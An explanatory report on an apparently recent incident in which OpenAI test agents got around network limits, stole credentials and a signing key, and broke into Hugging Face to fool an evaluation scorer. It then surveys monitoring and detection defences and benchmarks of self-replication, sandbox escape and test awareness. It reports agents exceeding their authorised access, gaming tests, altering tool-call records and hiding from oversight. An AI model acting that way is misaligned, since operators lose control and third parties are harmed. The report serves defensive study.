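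None of these agents told a person. METR searched the transcripts and found only three to six agents that considered it. One thought that reporting some exposed credentials was not its task, and another saw no user to notify. An agent that found a private key in some logs called for urgent containment, but it told only the other agents on the board.

METR's investigators had unusual access to about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' raw reasoning, but they spent only six days at OpenAI's offices and could not run the internal model. OpenAI set the dates they could cover (26 June to 13 July, with nearly all the material from 7 July on) and could remove non-public information from what they published. METR writes that, except where it notes otherwise, these removals left out nothing important to its conclusions. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the short pieces of text that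 a model processes), so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two models in the attack, and METR acknowledges that it cannot rule out that the model misled them.

The investigators did not examine how OpenAI handled its alerts, which was outside the agreed scope. The account of what OpenAI noticed and when therefore comes almost entirely from OpenAI, though the counts of agents have some independent support.

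### Looking for test answers

The agents wanted to pass their tests. Some ExploitGym tasks appear to be impossible: in OpenAI's trials, no model ever solved 198 of the 898. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one:

(0.93 / 198) ÷ (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

Within hours of setting up the main board, agents had worked out what the correct answers should look like. They didn't submit them, because they had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym and believed a scorer would also check how they had obtained each answer. They set out to learn how the scorer worked and how to fool it, and broke into Hugging Face, which some of them thought might hold clues. METR's understanding is that OpenAI had never switched on any check of how answers were obtained.

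OpenAI says the agents' motive was to find solutions. METR puts more weight on their interest in the scorer. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, about 60 mainly wanted to understand the scorer, and about 30 mainly wanted solutions or records of other agents' attempts. The difference matters little to an operator. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier on Security, 2026) quotes a passage in which Hugging Face takes a similar view, that the whole intrusion was an attempt to cheat on the evaluation.

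METR does not list survival among the agents' motives, and some agents acted against their own survival. Several agreed, when the results might help the others, to experiments that could crash their own runs. One agreed to a test that came with a warning of "permadeath" after another agent persuaded it. This evidence is not conclusive because, as Bostrom pointed out, software with many copies may care little about any single one. But the simplest reading is that the agents were trying to score well, for themselves or for the group.

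A warning system that looked for signs of self-preservation would probably have missed all this. It might even have done harm, because the true explanation, that the agent was only trying to finish its test, sounds reassuring. The staff on call on 27 June may have reasoned this way. An alarm based only on whether an agent has a route outside its permitted set avoids the problem, because the agent had such a route on 26 May, whatever its goal was.

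The incident also shows that an agent can seek a second source of something it already has for convenience, so doing this is weaker evidence of a motive beyond its task. These agents could already reach the internet through the package server when they took over the application at Modal. They wanted another route because the package server was clumsy to use and some sites rejected their requests.

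Intent still has some use as evidence. Many agents wrote that they were breaking the rules, as in "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." A monitor could search for such admissions, which are more common and easier to recognise than plans to survive. This works only while agents keep writing them where the monitor can read them.

### Signs that came to light later

According to Malwarebytes' *OpenAI explains how its AI agent breached Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI wrote on 28 July that it had found no similar behaviour by other models or agents. But OpenAI's August report described both the relays of 26 May and an incident on 19 July in which agents from a different internal model regained administrator access to the package server. Axios reported that Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that models of theirs had hacked real systems during pre-release tests.

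An independent researcher, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, then found evidence of earlier activity. *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*, a Reuters story in The Straits Times, reports evidence that OpenAI's agents took over two Hugging Face user accounts and sent oddly formatted files to the company's servers from 13 May. Researchers who reviewed the material thought the agents seemed to be mapping the network to find ways in, but found no sign that they had succeeded. OpenAI said it had already disclosed the event of 13 May. Its report mentions an agent that used an exposed Hugging Face credential that day to look for a biology file, but the probing seems to go beyond that.

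If the finding is right, agents would have been sending files to an outside platform 13 days before the date OpenAI gives for the first outside activity. The gap between that first activity and the decisive alert would grow from 54 days to 67. Wiedermann-Moeller thinks that catching the behaviour in May could have prevented the July attack. That is plausible, though OpenAI's record in June shows that noticing the agents was not enough to stop them.

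Another group of OpenAI's agents wrote about 18,000 posts on public websites, most of them on an old German wiki that had received 20 edits in the previous decade. These agents were supposed to be able to read the internet but not write to it. collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* says they were probably separate from the agents that attacked Hugging Face. Activity on the wiki collapsed a day after OpenAI employees learned of it, probably because OpenAI stepped in. If so, the company could act within a day once the right people understood the activity.

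### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI already had monitors that read its models' chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. It had run them mainly on models its staff used for coding, and much less on research runs such as ExploitGym. After the incident, it extended them to the training and testing of its most advanced models.

The new system is meant to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour, and the people paged can end the test. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive, OpenAI expects them to pause the test. The company is also working on a way to end a test automatically if nobody answers the page, and on tools that would halt every test of a given kind at once.

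The pause rule addresses the mistake of 27 June more directly than any new sensor, but its effect depends on what responders count as a false positive. The port-sweep alert was correct, but an approved test caused it, so a responder in a hurry might dismiss a similar alert as a false positive. OpenAI is drawing up a list of escalation triggers that includes attempts to get round boundaries and unauthorised coordination between runs. If responders treat these triggers as real whatever the agent's purpose, the rule should work.

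OpenAI claims that its present monitor would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. If the breach is dated from the first loss of data, at 04:38 on 11 July, the page would have arrived before 04:38 on 10 July. That is more than nine days before the real alert, and early enough to stop the tests. It is not an especially demanding standard, because the agents had been back on the internet since 00:06 on 8 July, and a monitor could have taken two full days to detect this and still met it.

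The claim is believable, given how openly the agents wrote about what they were doing. But OpenAI made it after studying the incident at length, and doesn't say how many other times the monitor would have paged someone that same week. That number matters because a team will respond very differently if it gets ten false pages a night rather than one a month.

The transcripts such a monitor reads may also be unreliable. METR found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those it examined, in which an agent had made the record of a tool call differ from what happened. All the cases were small trials, and the agents showed no sign of trying to disguise their reasoning. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its monitors read. That is hard to reconcile with METR's finding unless those monitors read some other record. An operator that traces alerts through tool-call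 logs, as Alibaba did, should check those logs against network records from outside the sandbox.

OpenAI also removed the package server from the environment where the agents ran and shortened the list of approved network destinations. It is adding controls that nothing running inside a test can alter, with separate alarms for attempts to get past them. It is also setting up tripwires, which are decoys that no legitimate program needs to access.

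Such attempts seem likely to continue. According to a report from November 2026, an internal model looked for another route when its proxy failed. OpenAI had seen the same pattern in training, where agents were most likely to probe their surroundings when the tools or internet access they expected were missing or broken. In some of those cases the agent completed its task and training rewarded it. An operator can't predict which flaw an agent will find, but it knows when one of its proxies is down and could watch outgoing traffic more closely until the proxy works again.

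## Signing keys and administrator accounts: two intrusions compared

OpenAI's repairs after each alert dealt mostly with network routes. But in July 2026 its agents also gained the ability to issue themselves credentials, and closing a route does not remove that ability.

A thief with a stolen signing key can open every account that the key covers, whereas a stolen password opens only one. The password stops working once the owner changes it, but a thief who has the key can make new credentials if the operator cancels those already in use.

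In most large systems, an issuer checks a user's password once and gives the user's program a token, a short digital statement such as "this is user 41, an administrator, until 3 p.m." The issuer signs the token with a private key, and each service checks the signature with the matching public key. *Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse* (Galluzzo and Regenscheid, 2025), draft guidance for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, calls this design stateless if the service never contacts the issuer, and stateful if services check each session with a central server. Stateless systems cope better with heavy traffic and work across organisations, but their tokens are harder to cancel before they expire.

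To shut out someone with a copied signing key, the operator has to make every service stop trusting that key. This also invalidates every legitimate user's tokens, so an operator will hesitate to do it on suspicion alone.

A copied key differs a little from K2, the second issuer in the earlier example. A system that has copied the key can sign its own tokens, so switching off the issuer's server no longer stops it. But the services still check those tokens against one public key. An operator that runs the services can remove that key, and one that doesn't has to ask their owner to remove it.

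An administrator account gives similar power, since an administrator can usually create more accounts and credentials. Unlike a copied key, which isn't listed anywhere, each new account appears on the server's list of users.

### What OpenAI's agents acquired

OpenAI has published dates for several acquisitions on its package server:

| Date | What agents acquired | Discovery or removal |
|---|---|---|
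| 26 June | Two administrator accounts | Responders found an unauthorised account on 5 July |
| 9 July | Access tokens valid for a year | Not stated |
| 13 July | A copy of the server's signing key, and an administrator token made with it | Found in the investigation that began on 19 July |
| 19 July | Administrator access again, using key material left on the server | Date of discovery not stated |
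| 19 July | Another administrator account | Responders deleted it about eight hours later |

The administrator accounts created on 26 June were discovered nearly nine days later, and only because the server broke down. OpenAI's timeline lists two accounts, created nine minutes apart, but its description of what responders found mentions only one. Responders may have missed the other, or the description may be imprecise. The discrepancy matters only if the rebuilt server kept the old list of users, and OpenAI doesn't say whether it did.

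The signing key was harder to deal with. Agents took it on 13 July, made an administrator token that the server accepted, and within half an hour had used the token to list the server's users, groups and permissions. A copy of the key also went to a site outside OpenAI.

Six days later, in a separate test, agents running on a different internal model found key material that earlier agents had left in server storage that required no login. The key still worked, and they regained administrator access. OpenAI points out that they did not need to keep a hidden program running on the server, because they could create a new administrator credential at any time.

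An operator could therefore have stopped every agent that took part in the theft and still faced the same problem with the next batch of agents. A plan for stopping a system needs to list the keys to replace as well as the runs to end.

In the first hours of 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created. OpenAI gives creation dates for only three such accounts, so at least 19 of the 22 have no public date. Deleting the accounts was necessary, but anyone with the signing key could have created another. OpenAI doesn't mention replacing the key. It did rebuild the affected cluster and remove the package server from the agents' environment, so no server there would accept a forged token.

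The agents also used signing material from Hugging Face. On 12 July, one of them made a token with it and downloaded a private 731-megabyte file. OpenAI could stop the agent, but only Hugging Face could make its own services reject the token.

The story of 19 July comes from OpenAI alone, because METR's investigation did not cover the later compromise of OpenAI's own systems.

### How the State Department noticed forged tokens

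Human attackers had done something similar to Microsoft three years earlier. In May 2023 a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558, which US investigators link to the Chinese government, began reading email on Microsoft's servers with tokens it had signed itself. The fullest account is *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel that included security experts from industry.

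The group got into mailboxes at 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts, and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. Its signing key dated from 2016 and should have worked only for consumer accounts. Because of a flaw in how Microsoft's email service checked tokens, the key could open essentially any mailbox on the service, including those of businesses and governments. Microsoft drew up 46 hypotheses about how the group got the key, but still did not know when the review ended.

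State's security staff noticed unusual access to the department's mail on 15 June. The next day they saw several alerts from a rule they had written and named "Big Yellow Taxi". The rule used a log called MailItemsAccessed, which records each time a program opens items in a mailbox. Staff had used the log to list every application that normally accessed the department's mailboxes and how it behaved, and the rule raised an alert when access departed from that pattern.

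The State Department could see that an unfamiliar program was reading diplomats' mail, although the rule did not address forged tokens. It could not have known that a signature was improper, because it had no access to Microsoft's issuing records. Galluzzo and Regenscheid write that in many real cases of token compromise, account activity and log data were the only means of detection.

The activity behind the alerts could have passed for normal, and the rule had raised false alarms before. State Department staff rated the event as moderate, but they investigated anyway and contacted Microsoft the same day. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders also had an explanation that made what they saw look harmless, and they let the test continue.

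Even so, State detected the intrusion late, a month after the first known access to any victim's email on 15 May. The intrusion may have begun before that, because standard logs went back only 30 days.

### Who lacked the log

State could see MailItemsAccessed because it paid for Microsoft's premium government licence. Few, if any, other victims had bought it. The Commerce Department had not, and it learned of its intrusion from Microsoft on 23 June. Microsoft first dated the theft of Commerce's data to 21 June, but audit records it supplied later showed access on 6 June. Microsoft switched on the better logging for Commerce but could not supply past entries because it had never collected them. The British victims also lacked the log, so Britain's National Cyber Security Centre could not check what Microsoft told it about earlier activity.

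The missing log would have helped, because when CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, reproduced the way the intruders had extracted email, it concluded that they could not have avoided creating MailItemsAccessed entries. CISA's *Enhanced Monitoring to Detect APT Activity Targeting Outlook Online* (2023), a public advisory issued with the FBI that July, refers to State only as a federal agency that had identified and reported suspicious activity.

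Buying the licence alone would not have been enough. The log is enormous, and the Cyber Safety Review Board was told that few organisations analysed it in detail. The State Department's rule drew on three years of experience with odd mailbox access, which a small company is unlikely to have. The board recommended that cloud providers include logs of all access to customers' business data at no extra charge and keep them for at least six months.

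### Why investigators looked in the wrong place

Microsoft first assumed that the intruders had stolen credentials or broken into State's devices. British investigators followed Microsoft's early advice and spent two days collecting devices from victims. A forged token with a valid signature looks like an ordinary login, so investigators suspect a breach on the customer's side. Microsoft realised only on 26 June, ten days after State's call, that the tokens had not come from its own identity system.

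The Cyber Safety Review Board says Microsoft invalidated the key on 24 June, which is puzzling because it dates the discovery of the forgery to 26 June. It also says Microsoft had cleared stored data in other systems by 27 June so that credentials derived from the key would stop working. Whichever date is right, Storm-0558 turned almost at once to phishing (tricking people into giving up their passwords) to get back into the same mailboxes, which suggests that its tokens had failed.

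Withdrawing the key also made the investigation easier. Investigators had previously had to separate forged tokens from genuine ones. Once Microsoft's own systems stopped signing with the key, any new token that carried its signature had to come from the intruders, who kept trying to use it.

### Accounts and keys that nobody requested

An operator can compare the accounts and keys on each server with a record of approved requests. Galluzzo and Regenscheid recommend an inventory that lists each key's type and purpose, where it is used and stored, and when it should be replaced.

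A comparison like this would have caught the administrator accounts on the evening of 26 June, when agents created them. That was a day before the port-sweep alert and just over two weeks before the breach of Hugging Face. A package server needs few administrators, so a person could check each new one by hand. This looks like the easiest of the checks that OpenAI seems to have lacked.

A check for new keys would have missed the theft of 13 July, because a copied key is not a new key. Storm-0558 also held a copy of a key that Microsoft had made. In that case, an inventory with dates would have helped by showing that the key was still valid more than two years after March 2021, when Microsoft had meant to retire it. Microsoft had no automatic alert for old keys in its consumer system.

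The comparison must also run where the server's administrators can't alter it. An agent with administrator rights may be able to hide an account, and an agent that can file requests may be able to create the records that make an account look approved.

### Tokens without a record of issue

An issuer can expose forged tokens by giving each token a unique number and recording it, so that services can look up the number when someone presents the token. If the number is not in the issuer's records, either the issuer did not make the token or it failed to record it.

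Google rebuilt its identity system around this idea as far as it could, after a 2009 attack by a group since linked to Storm-0558. The Cyber Safety Review Board recommends the practice to other cloud providers. It concluded that Microsoft could probably have detected or stopped the 2023 intrusion on its own if it had checked for forged tokens.

Other companies' services that rely on a cloud provider's issuer can't query its database in this way, according to the review. An operator can still compare the two sets of records afterwards, which gives a warning but does not block the token. The record of issue also has to be nearly complete. If it loses one entry in a million and services accept ten million tokens a day, about ten legitimate tokens a day will look forged.

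OpenAI's package server was an easier case than Microsoft's worldwide email service, because one server both issued and accepted the tokens. The administrator token of 13 July would have had no matching entry in a record of issued tokens. But agents were running code on that server when they took the key, so the record would have had to be kept on another machine.

Matching tokens to issue records would have failed on 26 June. A flaw led the server itself to issue the agents' first administrator token, so the records would have shown it as genuine. The same is true of the one-year tokens of 9 July. The check shows only whether the issuer made a token, so catching these cases also requires comparing what the issuer granted with what each user was entitled to.

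As a simpler test, some cloud providers put private data of their own in each token, so that a token without it can be recognized as a forgery. The Cyber Safety Review Board acknowledges that an intruder might notice this data and copy it. The test is a poor substitute for looking up every token, but it is a useful extra alarm on systems that can't do that.

### Decoy credentials

A decoy credential is a password, token or key that looks useful but has no legitimate use. The defender leaves it where an intruder might look and raises an alarm if anyone tries it. Since no legitimate program needs it, false alarms should be rare.

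The behaviour of OpenAI's agents suggests that decoy credentials would work well against agents like them. Before sharing the 14 Hugging Face credentials it found on 10 July, one agent confirmed that their accounts could write to the platform. If one of the 14 had been a decoy, its owner could have received an alert about 19 hours before Hugging Face's server first returned internal data. The owner would then have had to work out whose agent it was.

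A decoy that raised an alarm when read would have caught the agents that went through 956 stored secrets on 19 July, but its alarm would have come more than two and a half hours after the alert OpenAI actually received.

A more selective intruder might avoid the decoys. Suppose a store holds 966 credentials, ten of them decoys, and an intruder tries 100 at random. The probability that it misses all ten is

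(866/966) × (865/965) × … × (857/957) ≈ 0.33

so the alarm goes off about two times in three. Real intruders don't choose at random, and one that recognises decoys could do much better.

Decoy credentials don't catch an intruder who already has a working key. Storm-0558 and the agents that reused the key on 19 July could both sign tokens without trying another credential. If an alarm goes off whenever a decoy is read, backup programs and security scanners can also trigger it, because they open everything. The defender can exempt these programs, but an intruder who takes one over can then read the decoys unnoticed. OpenAI hasn't said whether its planned tripwires include credentials.

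### Public certificate logs

Website certificates are one kind of credential that is already publicly recorded. A certificate is a signed statement that links a web address to a public key, and a website uses it to prove its identity. Certificate authorities issue certificates and submit them to public logs under a system called Certificate Transparency. Chrome and Safari reject most public certificates that lack proof of submission, so unlogged certificates are of little use on the open web.

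Anyone can search the logs, so a company can ask for an alert whenever a certificate appears for an address under its domain, and check whether its staff requested the certificate. If an agent set up a web server at a new address under that domain and obtained a certificate for it, the company could find out without access to the server.

The logs are hard to rewrite unnoticed. Each log computes a short fingerprint for every pair of entries, then for every pair of fingerprints, and so on until a single value remains. Changing an old entry changes this value, and outsiders can detect the change because they have saved the original. To prove that it contains a particular certificate among a billion, a log needs to supply only about 30 fingerprints, because 2³⁰ is slightly more than a billion.

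None of this would have revealed the thefts at Microsoft or OpenAI. The logs cover certificates for public websites, not keys that sign login tokens. A company's internal certificates are usually not logged either. Even for a public website, stealing the private key behind an existing certificate creates no new entry.

An agent can also run a public server without a certificate that would reveal it. A relay on a hosting platform can use the certificate that the platform already has for all its customers' pages, and a server under an unrelated domain will not match a search for the company's name. Certificate logs are worth watching because searching them takes almost no effort, but finding nothing in them is weak evidence that the agent has not set up a server.

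Browsers enforce the use of certificate logs by refusing any certificate without proof that it was submitted to one. A company could similarly make its own services refuse any token without proof of an entry in a log that the issuer can't rewrite. This would be a form of the lookup that Google uses, but with a better-protected record.

### Key rotation

Engineers routinely replace keys, a practice called rotation, and this produces many of the events that a monitor for stolen or unauthorised keys would look for. A new key appears, and services begin to accept tokens with an unfamiliar signature. The old and new keys usually both work for a while so that nobody loses access during the change. Galluzzo and Regenscheid also describe legitimate reasons to copy keys between machines, such as sharing heavy traffic, surviving the failure of one machine and keeping backups.

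If a company has 50 issuers and replaces each one's key every month, it gets 600 new keys a year, or nearly 12 a week. Staff would soon ignore an alarm that went off for every new key. It is more useful to check whether the key appeared on schedule, came from the system that performs rotations, and has an entry in the inventory. Automatic rotation makes unscheduled keys easier to spot, because people are not replacing keys by hand at irregular times.

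Delaying key rotation to avoid disruption would be a mistake. Microsoft used to rotate its consumer signing keys manually and infrequently, and stopped altogether after a manual rotation contributed to a major cloud outage in 2021. It had already automated rotation for business accounts but had not finished doing so for consumer accounts, so the 2016 key was still valid when Storm-0558 used it. The Cyber Safety Review Board recommends rotating keys automatically and frequently, for example every month, and monitoring the rotation system itself.

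Monthly rotation would have invalidated a key that was seven years old, but it would have been less likely to protect OpenAI. If an operator replaces a key every 30 days and a thief copies it at a random moment, the copy works for 15 days on average. The chance that a scheduled replacement would have fallen in the six days between the theft on 13 July and the reuse on 19 July is one in five. OpenAI needed to detect that agents had taken the key and replace it immediately.

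Replacing a key also fails if the intruder can still reach the place where the new one is stored, or if services still accept the old one. In Fierce Network's *Identity token management is critical for CSPs in the AI era*, Galluzzo advises companies to keep signing keys out of unsecured storage, and to invalidate and destroy old keys completely once they are out of use. The agents of 19 July got back in with a key that other agents had left in open storage and that the server still accepted.

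## Tests of whether models can obtain compute, money and credentials

An operator can't watch every account, key and server equally closely, so it helps to know which ones AI agents can already obtain. Researchers test a model's ability by telling it to acquire something, and its inclination by leaving something within reach to see whether the model takes it without being told to.

### RepliBench

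The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published RepliBench in April 2025 to measure self-replication, in which an AI system sets up a working copy of itself on another computer. RepliBench divides this into four parts: obtaining resources, copying out the model's weights (its parameters), deploying them on new hardware, and persisting there. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50% on 15 of RepliBench's 20 groups of tasks.

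That score is more generous than it sounds, because it counts a task as solved if at least one of ten attempts succeeds. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in ten is

1 − (1 − p)¹⁰

If each attempt has an independent 0.07 probability of success, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 52%. An agent that can keep trying needs only one success, but it will fail about 13 times first, on average, and each failure may leave evidence in a log.

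RepliBench also scored the parts separately. An agent that completes each of four parts half the time would complete all four in one attempt out of 16. Air and colleagues cite an AISI report from December 2025 in which success on self-replication tests rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. AISI had not seen a model attempt self-replication spontaneously.

### Copying a model onto a hacked server

In May 2026, Air and colleagues at Palisade Research combined the steps in one test. Each run used two simulated machines on a closed network. One held the agent and a model's files, and the other ran a website with one simple security flaw. The researchers instructed the agent to break into the second machine, find a login credential there and use it to install a working copy of the model. A run succeeded if the copy answered requests.

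| Model running the agent | Obtained credentials | Copied the model's files | Working copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 100% | 22% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 100% | 86% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 97% | 97% | 81% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 72% | 19% | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 58% | 56% | 33% |

From the start, the Claude models took the credential easily. OpenAI's GPT-5 obtained one in 46 of 47 runs but never produced a working copy, while its successor GPT-5.4 produced a working copy in 33% of runs. The rapid improvement was in moving large files and getting a model server to start.

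An alarm on the stolen credential would have gone off 18 times for every completed copy with Opus 4, but only 1.2 times with Opus 4.6. A defender who missed most of the Opus 4 alarms would still have had plenty of notice. Failed attempts no longer give much extra warning, at least against targets as easy as these.

All these rates leave out runs in which the model refused. GPT-5.4 refused 46 of 82 times, so its success rate drops to 15% across all runs. But refusals were erratic. Qwen3.5-122B refused 62% of the time at one target, 78% at another and never at a third. Anyone who has a model's weights can also remove its safety training, so an outside defender can't count on refusals from a model like Qwen.

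The Claude and GPT agents had no access to their own weights, so they installed a copy of Qwen3.5-122B instead. The 81% therefore measures how well Opus 4.6 installs a freely available model on someone else's machine. It does not measure whether Opus could get its own weights out of Anthropic, which would be much harder.

The Qwen copies could go on to attack further machines. In the simulated network, the success rate was 9% at the second machine and 6% at the third, again without refusals. Air and colleagues then rented four real machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, and gave Qwen3.6-27B one instruction on the first. It reached the other three in succession in 2 hours and 41 minutes, with nobody intervening. The paper describes only one such chain, so it doesn't show how often this would happen.

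The researchers warn that a spreading agent of this kind would have "no single off switch". Their experiment had one, because they had rented all the machines and could end the rentals. If the machines had belonged to strangers, stopping every copy would have meant finding all four owners, or the three companies that supplied the hardware. Each successful hop to a stranger's machine would add another machine that has to be shut down and that the original operator doesn't control.

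### What a defender could have seen

The largest Qwen model's files totaled about 119 gigabytes. Transferring them in half an hour requires an average of more than 500 megabits per second, which is hard to miss on a server that normally sends out web pages. Air and colleagues also list unusual processor use, new model-serving programs and network scanning as visible signs.

AI companies move large models around every day, so a large transfer may not stand out. In some runs, most often with Opus 4.6, the agent downloaded the model from Hugging Face rather than copying it from the first machine. An operator watching for a large outgoing transfer would have seen nothing, although the owner of the second machine could have seen the files arrive. Looking for a new model server on a machine that should not have one would work whether the agent copied the model or downloaded it.

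The other difficulty is speed, since each replication took between 30 and 60 minutes. Air and colleagues compare this with the security firm Mandiant's figure of a median of ten days for companies to detect an intrusion. The comparison is a little unfair, because human intruders often try to avoid detection and these agents had no reason to. But an alert that nobody reads until Monday morning is still too slow for a replication that takes an hour or less.

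The test setup also made the task much easier for the agents. They knew their target's address, the target had suitable processors, and its credentials were stored where the website could reach them, which real websites rarely allow. For the Qwen models, a second agent took over the copying so that the first didn't run out of working memory. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle outside the laboratory is probably finding reachable, vulnerable servers with enough processing power, but they did not test whether agents could do this.

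### Replication under repeated shutdown

In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, a Shanghai AI Laboratory report, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested what agents do when something keeps shutting down their copies. They ran each agent on a Kubernetes cluster, a group of machines whose software keeps a chosen number of copies of each service running. Kubernetes calls each such group of copies a deployment.

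The researchers told each agent to keep its own service available and warned it that the cluster might remove copies to free up resources. An automated process then kept removing the copies. An agent passed only if it created a new, separate deployment, which the process would not remove.

Of 21 model variants, 18 launched extra copies in at least some runs, but only seven ever passed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest pass rate at 70%, followed by DeepSeek-V3 at 50%. Every published rate is a multiple of 10%, which suggests ten runs per model. If so, the 70% is compatible with a true rate from about 40% to 89%.

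Agents that failed usually kept adding copies to the deployment that was shrinking, where one process could still remove them all. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash exceeded three instances in 80% of runs but passed the test in only 20%. A cap on the number of copies, or an alarm when an agent hits the cap, would have caught these agents early.

Liu and colleagues call the successful move an "escape", which overstates it. The new deployment ran on the same cluster, so whoever controlled the cluster could delete it as easily as the old one. The agents also had the access they needed and an instruction to stay running, and a human engineer with that instruction might well have done the same. The result is better evidence of administrative skill than of a wish to survive. It is also dated, because none of the models tested is newer than May 2025.

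### Credentials on a hardened network

AISI's latest test, Zero Energy, is much harder than either of these. It simulates a company network with separate corporate, management and research sections, and AISI did not plant any route through it. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the models began with a connection to the network but no account on it. They had to recover a secret belonging to the research section's built-in administrator, which would give them control of that section's Windows machines.

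OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra did this in every completed run. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Current models can therefore obtain administrator credentials even on a network that someone has worked to secure.

GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, but some of the agents that broke into Hugging Face ran on it. A model that fails a test alone may still succeed at the same task when working with other agents.

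Some of the test's conditions favoured the models. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, and a mistake in the network's setup let them reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. Credential Guard, a Windows feature that protects stored credentials, was off because it didn't work well with the simulation, a notable omission in a test of credential theft. However, Help Net Security also reports AISI's view that better tools, a bigger budget or human guidance could improve the results.

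### How often models take what they were not given

A model's inclination can depend heavily on the situation. Air and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which Greenblatt and others trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests. The model then copied out its own weights in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in the control condition.

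Anthropic has since measured something closer to daily work. It built more than 1,800 scenarios in a sandbox that it had weakened on purpose, and placed credentials and files outside. Most of the scenarios had no solution inside the sandbox. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) gives the share in which each model used the outside material:

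| Model | Share of scenarios |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

The gap between Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 is about four cases out of 1,800, which is too small to be meaningful. The fall from 39% is far too large to be due to chance. An operator who had measured Mythos 5 and assumed that its successors would behave the same way would have greatly overestimated the risk they posed.

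A rate of 3.1% probably overstates how often the model does this in ordinary work, because most real tasks have an honest solution. But operators run many agents. If 22 agents each faced a scenario like these, there would be about a 50% chance that at least one of them took outside credentials or files. The behaviour also doesn't always require a weakened sandbox. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that an outside tester had seen Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw to read files outside its environment. Anthropic rated the incident as low severity.

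### When the model suspects a test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

Anthropic uses a stricter measure. An investigator with tools for reading a model's internal state reviews each transcript, and a judge then scores how much awareness of the test shaped the model's behavior. By this measure, awareness affected a concrete choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts and 36% of Opus 5.5's. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic says little about how the choices changed, or by how much. The objection is fair, because operators need to know how awareness changes a model's behavior.

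One small experiment suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task with a tempting shortcut and added one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The line reduced Claude Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% of runs to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. The finding bears on the 3.1% figure because Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). However, the experiment covers one task, and peralice calls the work very tentative.

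How much could suspicion be hiding? Let s be the share of scenarios in which the model suspects a test, a the rate at which it takes outside credentials or files when suspicious, and u the rate when it isn't. The measured rate r is then

r = s·a + (1 − s)·u

With r = 3.1%, the rate in unsuspected scenarios, u, depends on s and on how strongly suspicion restrains the model:

| Share of scenarios suspected (s) | u if suspicion stops the behaviour | u if suspicion cuts it to a fifth |
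|---|---|---|
| 96% | 78% | 13% |
| 43% | 5.4% | 4.7% |

The 78% is an upper limit, not an estimate. Both values of s come from other tests, and a model may consider that it is being tested without changing its behavior. If suspicion has no effect, u is 3.1%, the same as the overall rate. The published figures are consistent with the behavior being either rare or common, so an operator shouldn't relax its monitoring because of the 3.1%.

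Models don't always restrain themselves when they suspect a test, either. OpenAI's agents knew they were taking a test when they broke into Hugging Face. A model may restrain itself only when it thinks the test measures its conduct, as the model in peralice's experiment was told.

The problem is probably worst in tests of whether models can obtain resources. *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, reports that Mythos Preview, an earlier Anthropic model, privately considered that it was being tested in about 29% of transcripts from Anthropic's main set of behavioural tests, and more often when the scenario involved shutdown or a high degree of autonomy. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that such awareness may be more common than the company believes.

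### What the tests leave out

None of these experiments had a security team working against the agent. Palisade's targets had no intrusion detection, and Zero Energy had automated protection software but nobody to respond to it. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said the results provide no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. He added that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. The median run lasted 15.4 hours, so a team monitoring the network would have that long to notice suspicious activity.

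The tests are also short. Palisade ended its chain after three hops, with the last copy still running, and did not test whether the copies would survive a reboot, an expired password or an owner investigating a slow server. An agent has to get through all of these to keep a resource, and each gives somebody another chance to find it.

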